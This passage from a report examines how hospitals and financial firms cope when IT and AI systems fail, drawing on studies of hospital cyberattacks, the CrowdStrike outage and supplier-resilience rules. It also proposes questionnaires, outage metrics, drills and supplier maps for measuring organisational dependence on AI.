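Paper worked reasonably well for recording what staff could see for themselves. Two midwives checked each newborn's identity and wrote the labels by hand. Staff photographed scans with smartphones so that radiologists could assess them. Within two or three days, the hospital had word-processor forms for admissions, births and discharges, which staff filled in on laptops connected directly to printers.

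Information from before the attack was harder to replace. Staff didn't know who had appointments, so clinics treated whoever arrived. Staff also had no record of returning patients' blood types, so they kept transfusions to a minimum. The hospital recovered some medical histories by connecting laptops over the mobile network to Israel's national record system, which the attack had not reached.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and found more dangerous gaps. Some cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. If admitting staff missed an allergy, ward staff were unlikely to discover it later. Some hospitals had kept their instructions for urgent conditions on an internal website, which also went down.

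Large volumes of work were also hard to handle on paper. For three weeks in 2016, an English hospital was without the system that delivered its laboratory results. The laboratory, at a neighbouring hospital, normally handled about 2,000 samples a day and had relied on computers for 30 years. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues interviewed 16 staff for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* (2021) and found that the hospital had no agreed crisis plan and at first underestimated how long the failure would last. The hospital told doctors to request only urgent tests. Surgeons operated later in the day on patients who might need blood, to allow time to obtain it.

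*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) compared how long laboratory results took at two American hospitals during a ransomware attack and in the same period a year earlier. It reports that results took an average of 62%, or 20 minutes, longer during the attack. That figure appears to cover only the 11 types of test that slowed down. Across all 15 types, the average increase was 39%, and some types had very few records from the attack. Results for troponin, a blood test that helps to diagnose heart attacks, took twice as long.

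The true delay was probably much longer than either figure. The paper records usually stopped when the machine printed a result, so they left out the time needed to get it to a doctor. Staff described delays of several hours. At one of the two hospitals, the paper records were too incomplete to use. An organisation that wants to learn from an outage therefore needs a way to record its work that doesn't depend on the failed system or on busy people filling in extra forms.

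The laboratory struggled partly because doctors and nurses in other departments kept ordering the usual range of tests, unaware that laboratory staff now had to do by hand what machines normally did. A fallback plan that covers each department separately would not address this problem.

### Staff who remember the old way

The American nurses had no formal training for a failure of the electronic records system. Younger nurses relied on senior colleagues who had worked before it was introduced, and those colleagues became overloaded. The hospital complied with the relevant regulations and had a disaster plan, but its emergency department had never held a full drill.

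In the English hospital, consultants were mostly untroubled by losing routine blood tests, while junior doctors struggled. Several consultants said they had trained when fewer tests were available and could return to "old fashioned clinical skills". But seniority may explain the difference as much as training does, because a consultant has the authority to decide that a patient doesn't need a test, while a junior doctor may fear blame for not ordering one. The juniors also said some consultants were much less confident than others.

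If early training does matter, the number of people who can work manually will fall as they retire, even if nobody loses any skill. A hospital could miss this for years because its normal work would carry on. Deskilling and staff turnover would both reduce its ability to work without the system, but a refresher course is less likely to be enough for people who never learned the manual method than for those who are out of practice.

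Preparation can help staff keep working when a system fails. An abstract in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019) describes an intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London that kept working through an unplanned eight-hour failure. Its staff could open an offline copy of patients' charts from any computer on the network, or print one from designated backup computers if the network failed. But the hospital had no overall plan, and staff took longer to work out what had broken because the network faults were patchy. The unit's own team wrote both the unit's plan and the abstract.

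### What happened to patients

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best estimate of how ransomware affects patients. It links a database of attacks to records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. Straw and colleagues cite the same team's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, or about one a month.

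An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay explains the method, which uses difference-in-differences to compare 163 hospitals hit by 74 attacks with other hospitals in the same state. The comparison group leaves out hospitals in the local area, since patients might have gone to those instead. Focusing on patients already in hospital is sensible, because an attacked hospital can turn away new patients but can't choose who is already there.

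The published range understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect. The draft's main estimate was a rise of 21%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, while a comparison with hospitals attacked later gave 36%. The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some patients may have died in hospital instead of shortly after leaving it. Still, the rise was larger, at 36–55%, in attacks that caused reported ambulance diversions or treatment delays, as one would expect if the disruption was causing deaths.

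Smaller studies and internal reviews can easily miss harm. The English hospital's review of reported incidents found that the laboratory failure had harmed nobody, yet a consultant described a patient who received unnecessary treatment because staff missed a check that the computer normally did. Straw and colleagues found social media posts in which hospital workers said they hadn't reported problems related to cyberattacks because they feared losing their jobs. These posts can't show how often this happened, but they are a reason not to assume that nobody was harmed just because no incidents were reported.

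Other hospitals are an important part of the fallback. In the draft by McGlave and colleagues, emergency visits across the local area stayed about the same during an attack, so nearby hospitals must have taken nearly all the patients who went elsewhere. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in 2017. Admissions fell by about 6% a day at infected hospitals, but total activity across the health service did not change significantly.

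The extra patients put pressure on neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two emergency departments near a group of hospitals that was under attack for a month. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer and more of them left without seeing a doctor. Straw and colleagues cite another study of neighbouring hospitals, in which the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. This fall may depend on very few patients, since 4.5% could be one person in 22. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across all the attacks they studied.

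### The CrowdStrike failure

Neighbouring organisations are less able to help each other when their systems fail at the same time. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The computers crashed, and technicians had to repair each one in person. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals cancelled planned operations.

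*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%) and identifies 1,098 affected services. The team was already scanning hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks when the outage began.

| Type of service | Number affected | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct patient care | 239 | Patient records, scans, fetal monitoring |
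| Hospital operations | 169 | Staff rotas, printers, billing |
| Research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
| Irrelevant to care or unidentified | 631 | Donation pages, software still being tested |

These figures describe only computers, and Tully and colleagues did not measure delays to treatment, injuries or deaths. A hospital whose record system disappeared from the internet might still have been able to use it internally, or might have switched smoothly to paper.

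The count of 759 may also include some hospitals with unrelated faults. For most of the 759, the researchers counted a disruption when the number of responding internet addresses differed from normal by at least two standard deviations, which happens occasionally on ordinary days. In their other, more convincing test, they checked the connections through which hospitals share records with other software and found that failures rose from an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks to 128 on 19 July.

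Of the hospitals that the address scans identified, 58% appear to have recovered within six hours, while 8% took more than 48 hours. A paper system that works for an afternoon may not work for two days, as forms pile up and staff tire. Hospitals therefore need plans for outages of different lengths, especially because they rarely know at the start how long one will last.

The CrowdStrike failure also shows the limits of buying from several suppliers. Two record systems from different companies can crash together if both run on Windows computers with the same security software. A firm with several AI suppliers could miss a similar shared weakness if it doesn't check which networks, login systems and data centres they use.

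### Rules for banks and their suppliers

Financial firms have some of the most detailed legal duties to prepare for failures at outside technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many others. According to PwC Legal's *Financial Services*, these firms must report incidents, test their systems and manage technology risks, including those from outside suppliers. They remain fully responsible for these duties even if regulators oversee a supplier directly.

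RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that the law counts any outside company that provides software, cloud computing or data analytics as a technology supplier. A company that sells a bank access to an AI model would therefore normally count, and the bank would then have to plan for losing the model, just as it would for its payment software.

British rules require banks, insurers and other large financial firms to identify the important business services they provide to customers and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm became intolerable. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

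Suppose a bank uses AI to sort reports of stolen cards and sets a four-hour limit for responding to customers. If the AI fails for six hours, the bank must have another way to handle the reports before the four hours are up, whoever caused the failure. A second AI supplier would meet the requirement only if it kept working in the scenario being tested, and trained staff might meet it if there were enough of them. Under the rule, firms can choose their fallback but must test whether it is good enough.

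Both systems also let regulators oversee the most important suppliers. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and gives 13 July 2026 as the start of oversight. FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) notes that earlier that year a parliamentary committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers.

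The EU named its first 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data-centre and network companies and providers of specialist financial technology. Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*, published after the British announcement, still puts the EU total at 19. Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models.

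Some AI services may still come under this oversight indirectly. Google develops Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. But British oversight applies only to the services a designated company provides to the financial sector, and Katten says the resilience rules concern "systemic" services. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators may therefore examine Amazon's recovery plans but not Anthropic's.

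## Measuring dependence routinely

A bank that has to keep its services running through a failure needs to know in advance how much of its work depends on AI. Most of the evidence on dependence comes from events that researchers did not plan, such as Italy's ban or the load test that crashed the support agents' assistant. To track its dependence from year to year, an organisation can question its staff, analyse real outages, switch AI off on purpose or map the suppliers it relies on.

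| Measure | What it captures | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How people feel about AI and how they think they would manage without it | A few minutes per person | How well they would actually manage |
| Response to real outages | Work lost when AI fails without warning | Little, if the organisation already records its output | Whether staff have lost skill, and the effect of any tool that has not yet failed |
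| Planned drill with a test of unaided work | Speed and quality without AI, and how they change over the years | Some lost work and the organisers' time | Tasks too risky to include, and outages longer than the drill |
| Supplier map | Which failures would stop which work | Staff time to build it and keep it current | Whether staff could carry on without the supplier |

### Questionnaires

Oh and colleagues chose participants for their diary study partly with a questionnaire called the LLM-D12, named after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues developed it in *LLM-D12* (2025), using answers from 526 people in Britain. Six of its 12 statements cover "instrumental dependency", or relying on AI for tasks and decisions. One is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions." The other six cover "relationship dependency",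 or treating AI as a companion, and include "I share details about my private life with it."

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral option. Each half of the questionnaire has six statements, so its score ranges from 6 to 36. The British average for instrumental dependency was about 21. The ten Korean diarists, whom the researchers had picked as frequent and dependent users, averaged 24.

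Yankouskaya and colleagues used half of their sample to group statements that people answered in similar ways, then confirmed the two resulting groups with the other half. Answers within each group were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.84 for the instrumental statements and 0.91 for the relationship statements. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, found the same two groups of statements in a sample of 387 people in Turkey. They gave 55 of these people the questionnaire again a week later and judged the scores stable enough. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports the same structure among Spanish speakers.

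None of this establishes that high scorers would do badly without AI. Yankouskaya and colleagues compared people's scores only with their answers to questionnaires on trust in AI, attitudes to AI, internet addiction and enjoyment of thinking. A positive attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of instrumental dependency, so an enthusiast who could easily work without AI might score highly, especially as one statement is about how rewarding it feels to complete tasks with AI.

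Yankouskaya and colleagues started with 26 statements and dropped some, including the two closest to dependence as this report defines it. One, labelled "same performance without", failed an early check because people's answers to it did not correlate with their answers to the rest. They dropped the other, "more work without", because it overlapped too much with other statements. The researchers think some of the dropped statements reflected worries about digital technology in general.

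The wording is a more likely explanation for the first one. Judging from their labels, all seven statements that failed the early check appear to have been reversed, so that agreeing meant being less dependent. People often misread reversed statements. Only one of the eight reversed statements in the original list was kept, and the Turkish team later dropped it. The LLM-D12 may therefore have lost its most relevant statement because of how the researchers phrased it.

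The LLM Dependence Scale, which Zewei Li and three co-authors published in 2025, has 18 statements in two parts. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) explain that the "existential dependence" part covers symptoms of addiction, such as withdrawal and impaired functioning. They found that the "functional dependence" part largely measures trust in what the AI produces, although its name suggests a measure of how much someone's work relies on AI.

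*The association between large language model dependence and academic anxiety* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 473 Chinese nursing students, gives an example item that appears to come from this scale: "I believe that large language models possess all the functions I expect." Students rated their agreement from 1 to 5. A student could strongly agree and still write an excellent essay without help.

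Li and colleagues used only 11 statements, chosen for their relevance to nursing. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* uses nine of the 22 statements in a different scale. One of the nine, about having difficulty completing academic tasks without AI, is much closer to the right question, though students may misjudge the answer. When each team picks its own statements, nobody can compare scores across studies or follow them over time.

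### What people predict about losing AI

An August 2026 survey of software practitioners shows how much the answers depend on the question. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 119 people in 17 countries 18 questions about their habits. Respondents answered most of these on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), including one about how often they became irritable when AI was unavailable. The researchers also asked them to imagine arriving at work to find their AI tools gone and describe how this would affect their daily tasks.

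In these descriptions, 45 people expected to be slower or less efficient, and 35 expected little or no effect. Only a few mentioned emotions. Yet on most of the ten questions about addiction-related behaviour, more than half of the participants chose "often" or "very often", and participants commonly reported restlessness and irritability without AI. The fixed questions may have prompted people to report feelings they rarely have. People may also have left their feelings out of the descriptions because the researchers had asked about tasks.

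The descriptions can also be misleading. One participant wrote that losing AI "would not affect me that much" because they would wait until it came back. Someone who waits all day gets nothing done on the tasks they use AI for, so this answer may describe one of the largest losses in the survey. De Souza Santos and colleagues did not validate their questions statistically and warn that their results do not estimate how common any behaviour is.

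There is still no good evidence that a score on any of these scales predicts how much someone's work suffers when AI is removed. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, more than half of them of students. They conclude that the evidence points to weaker skills and worse performance when AI is unavailable, but two studies they describe of the effect on actual skills disagreed.

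Researchers could run the missing test simply by giving a group of workers the LLM-D12, taking AI away for a day and seeing whether the high scorers lost more output. If the true correlation between score and lost output were 0.3, about 85 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting it, provided they could measure each person's loss accurately. The diary study by Oh and colleagues came close, since all ten participants had a score and then lost access to AI, but nobody measured their output.

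Researchers can assess dependence by reading people's conversations with AI, without relying on survey answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, includes instructions for rating dependence from such conversations. Raters must not count heavy use, long conversations or politeness as dependence. They give more weight to how often signs of dependence appear, what is at stake and whether the user says outright that they can't do without AI. These rules are sensible, but the conversations take place only while the AI is working, so they don't show how users manage during an outage.

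### Measuring the response to an outage

Organisations that already count their output can measure what happened in a real outage:

outage response = (expected output − observed output) / expected output

Suppose a support team normally closes 100 cases a day, but closes 70 on a day when its AI assistant is down. The next day the assistant is back, and the team clears some of the backlog.

| | Expected | Closed | Difference |
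|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Next day | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Both days | 200 | 190 | −10 |

The outage response is 30% (30/100). The lasting loss is 10 cases, or 10% of a day's work. Both figures are useful because the lasting loss leaves out the 20 customers who got their answer a day late. That delay might be trivial for a question about an invoice but serious for a stolen card. The lasting loss also leaves out any overtime the team worked to catch up.

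Ideally, the manager would estimate expected output from similar teams that still had AI. The manager also needs to know how complete the outage was, because a 10% drop in output when only a third of requests failed might indicate as much dependence as a 30% drop during a total failure.

A rising outage response does not necessarily mean that staff are losing skill. The invented support worker's response rises for two different reasons.

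| | Year 1 | Year 2, if the AI improves | Year 2, if the worker loses skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a day with AI | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Cases a day without AI | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Outage response | 40% | 50% | 50% |

A better AI makes the worker more productive on ordinary days and no less productive during an outage, whereas a loss of skill makes outages worse and brings no benefit. Anyone who publishes an outage response should therefore also publish the worker's output on ordinary days and during the outage.

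### Why one outage is not enough

Even without an outage, the team won't close exactly 100 cases every day. Suppose its daily total has a standard deviation of 15, and the manager estimates the expected output from the previous 20 days. The 95% margin of error for a single day-long outage is then

1.96 × √(15² + 15²/20) ≈ 30 cases.

A measured response of 30% could therefore reflect a true response anywhere from 0 to 60%. Averaging nine separate outages would reduce the margin of error to about 10 percentage points, and averaging 36 would reduce it to 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the response from 30% to 40%, the firm would need about 37 outages before the rise and 37 after it. Most real outages last only an hour or two, and the team would normally close perhaps 20 cases in that time, so chance would affect each measurement even more.

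Averaging across many teams reduces the margin of error less when they all go through the same outage, because a public holiday abroad or a burst of customer complaints can affect all of them that day. If the correlation between the teams' chance variation is 0.1, the average for 50 teams in one outage has a margin of about 10 points, and even with thousands of teams the margin would stay above 9. If each of the 50 teams had its outage on a different day, the margin would be about 4 points.

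Cheng and colleagues used ChatGPT outages to measure AI-assisted trading, and their measure is noisy for individual companies for the same reason. A researcher therefore needs many outages on different dates. A firm with a reliable supplier may have only a few a year, but it can create the rest itself.

### Designing a drill

In a drill, an organisation switches AI off for some of its staff and measures how well they work without it. A firm with 40 support teams like the one above could pick two working days a year at random for each team, giving 80 drills a year. Staff would know that drills happen but not when. The other teams would keep their AI on each drill day, and the firm would use their output to estimate what the drilled team would have produced with AI.

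Because the drills fall on different days, the margin of error for the yearly average is only about 3.4 percentage points, if the comparison teams add little error. The firm would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points from one year to the next. If a team loses 30% of a day's output in each drill and makes up two-thirds of that afterwards, the 80 drills lose 8 team-days of work in total, or about 0.1% of the roughly 8,800 team-days that the 40 teams work in a year.

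The tasks should be ones where a mistake or a day's delay does little harm, such as routine questions about accounts. A hospital could use simulated patients for anything urgent. The firm must also decide what counts as AI. If it blocked ChatGPT but left an AI summary at the top of every web search, the test would measure only the loss of one product. Staff may also use AI on their phones. A firm testing a plan that relies on a second supplier should keep that supplier available, but the result will then show how well the plan works, not how well staff work without AI.

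Counting closed cases could hide a drop in quality. Suppose customers normally reopen 5 of the team's 100 closed cases because the answer didn't work, but reopen 10 of the 70 closed during a drill. The team has then solved 60 cases instead of 95, so the response is 37% rather than the 30% calculated from closed cases. For written work, the firm could mix letters from the drill with ordinary ones and have someone grade them without knowing which are which.

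Recording output hour by hour would help explain the loss. If a team closes half its usual number of cases in the first hour and 90% by the afternoon, most of the problem was readjusting to the old methods. If it is still at 70% at the end of the day, the team probably has too few people or lacks the skill to work faster. A few longer drills of perhaps three days would show whether the team keeps improving or starts to tire. The firm should also record how long the backlog takes to clear once AI returns.

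The diary that Oh and colleagues used is a good model for collecting the details. In each entry, participants recorded what they would have typed, how hard the task was, how stressful it was to go without AI, and how they dealt with the task instead. An employer could ask for a few such entries per drill to find tasks that nobody knows how to do by hand, which a team average could easily hide.

To track skill, the firm needs a separate test of unaided work, as airlines have for pilots. Every few months, some staff could solve the same kind of case without AI or help from colleagues. Each test would need new cases of equal difficulty, so that people couldn't remember the answers. As in the colonoscopy studies, the most useful comparisons would be with scores from before staff started using AI and with a group that continues to work without it.

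Drills also change what they measure, since a team that works without AI twice a year gets some practice at it. The practice is good for the firm but makes the results a poor guide to teams that never have drills. The firm could keep some randomly chosen teams out of the programme for a year or two and then test them for the first time. If they do much worse than the others, the drills are useful training.

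### Consent and safety

Employees may find it hard to refuse a study run by their employer. Oh and colleagues told their volunteers beforehand that they could quit at any time if going without AI became too stressful, and a university ethics board approved the study. A firm could offer its staff the same right and have someone outside the management chain handle opt-out requests. Staff should know in general terms what the drills involve, so the firm does not need to pretend that a server has broken.

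People who opt out will often be those who depend on AI most, as METR found with its developers. The firm should report how many people declined or stopped early alongside the outage response. If 5% of staff opt out one year and 25% the next, a steady response among those who remain doesn't show that dependence is steady across the whole staff.

Managers should see results for teams, not individuals. An employee who expects a bad score to affect their pay has a reason to cheat or work through lunch, and either would make the firm look better prepared than it is. Some people use AI because of a disability, for example to turn speech into text. Taking it away from them would be unfair and provide no useful information about the firm's fallback plans.

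Each drill also needs someone who can end it at once. The organisers should agree beforehand on what would make them stop early, such as a queue longer than a set limit or a real failure elsewhere in the firm. They also need to test that they can switch the AI back on, since even OpenAI's engineers struggled to undo their own change in December 2024.

### Mapping suppliers

A supplier map lists an organisation's important tasks and everything each one needs. For a task that uses AI, this includes the model, the company that runs it, the data centre, the network and the login system.

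| What fails | Tasks that stop |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, counting only the firm's own contracts with it | 4 |
| OpenAI, also counting other companies' software that uses its models | 6 |
| The network that carries traffic to all the firm's online AI services | 9 |

An OpenAI failure would stop six tasks, but a manager who looked only at the contracts would count four, because the other two depend on OpenAI through software from companies like Prepr. A failure like Cloudflare's in November 2025 would stop the nine tasks that share a network. Only the tenth, which uses a model on the firm's own computers, would continue.

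A map can reveal these shared weaknesses before anything fails, which neither a questionnaire nor past outages can do reliably. Compiling it takes little besides staff time, but suppliers may refuse to name their own suppliers, and a company can switch its product to another model overnight. The map also doesn't show how well people would cope with an outage. If two offices both relied on Claude for all their letters, losing it might reduce one office's output by 5% and the other's by 80%.

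### Official figures

Governments mostly count how many people and firms use AI. According to Turkish figures that Coşkun Aslan and colleagues cite, the share of businesses using at least one AI technology rose from 2.7% in 2021 to 7.5% in 2025, and 19.2% of people aged 16 to 74 used AI. Such figures are useful for tracking adoption, but they don't distinguish a firm that uses AI for occasional design work from one that can't answer its customers without it. A statistics office could add a question about which activities would stop if AI were unavailable for a day. The answers would be guesses, but a rise in the number of firms reporting that they would have to stop would still be worth investigating.

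Financial regulators have gone further. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, published a report on how authorities could track AI adoption and the weaknesses it might create. The board found that most authorities were at an early stage and that a lack of comparable data was holding them back. It described indicators they could use and presented a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few generative AI suppliers. EU rules already require financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which regulators can use to start mapping suppliers across the industry.

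These efforts could show a regulator that 50 banks rely on the same AI company, but the regulator would need results from outages or drills to find out how much work the banks could do without it. Many banks must already test whether they can keep important services running, so the regulator could ask them to report expected and observed output from those tests in a standard form.

AI companies hold much of the data that researchers would need to learn more from real outages. Besides incident notices and availability percentages, the companies could publish a few more figures, totalled across all customers so that they reveal nothing about individuals. Researchers can now only guess at what these figures would show.

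| Figure a company could publish | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Requests received and failed, minute by minute | When the outage really began and how complete it was |
| Requests from each country and type of customer | Who lost access, and who could serve as a comparison group |
| New requests while a rival was down, with automatic retries counted separately | Whether people switched, and whether retries overloaded the service |
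| Requests in the following days, compared with normal | How much AI-assisted work people had postponed |

The third row would help settle why Gemini had trouble during the overlapping failures of 3 September 2026. Companies that don't want to reveal how much business they have could publish each figure as a percentage of a normal day's traffic, or release it six months later. Government AI safety institutes would be well placed to combine the data, because some already work with several of these companies to test their models.

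### Objections to measuring dependence

A high score on a dependence scale is often nothing to worry about, because depending on a good tool is efficient. Yankouskaya and colleagues write that dependency does not necessarily mean that something is wrong, although they also define instrumental dependency as "overreliance". Coşkun Aslan and colleagues found no link between dependency and how much people enjoy thinking, and suggest that users may be handing over work strategically, not to avoid mental effort. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) presents a questionnaire with a separate score for limited uses, such as outlining or revising a sentence, in which students still supply the ideas.

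But even efficient dependence can require a backup. The team that closes 100 cases with AI and 70 without it may be right to keep using AI, but its manager still needs to know about the 30-case drop. That drop is a reason to avoid AI only if a backup would cost more than AI saves, or if no backup is good enough.

Another objection is that people prepare for tests. A team that knew about Thursday's drill could finish its hardest cases on Wednesday and leave the easy ones for Thursday. Random dates prevent most of this, and the firm can check for the rest by looking for unusual output just before each drill. It should also compare drills with real outages. If teams lose 15% of their output in drills and 35% when the AI really fails, the drills are too easy. Some preparation is welcome, however, because a team that keeps printed instructions in case of a drill will also have them during an outage.

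The objection that an indicator can become a target is harder to answer. Suppose a manager earns a bonus for reducing the outage response and does so by restricting AI on ordinary days. Expected output falls from 100 cases to 80, while output during an outage stays at 70. The outage response drops from 30% to 12.5%, although the team copes no better with an outage and closes 20 fewer cases on ordinary days. Publishing both outputs would expose this, but it wouldn't show whether a manager had kept the best manual workers on the teams most likely to face a drill. The safest course is to keep the results out of bonuses and league tables, and to have someone other than the manager choose the dates and check the counts.

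Finally, nobody has agreed on how much dependence is too much. The LLM-D12 has no established cutoff for dangerous dependence, and an outage response of 30% has no fixed meaning. For a single service, the organisation can work out a limit from what its customers need. If 60 of the team's 100 daily cases are urgent, it can tolerate a response of up to 40%, provided staff can tell which cases are urgent without AI. An ambulance control room may be unable to tolerate even 5%. British banks already set limits of this kind for their important services.

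That approach doesn't extend easily to a whole country, because there is no single minimum output to protect, and a modest average could hide a few services that would collapse. A government would learn more by tracking which essential services could not meet their own minimum without AI, and whether their number was growing.
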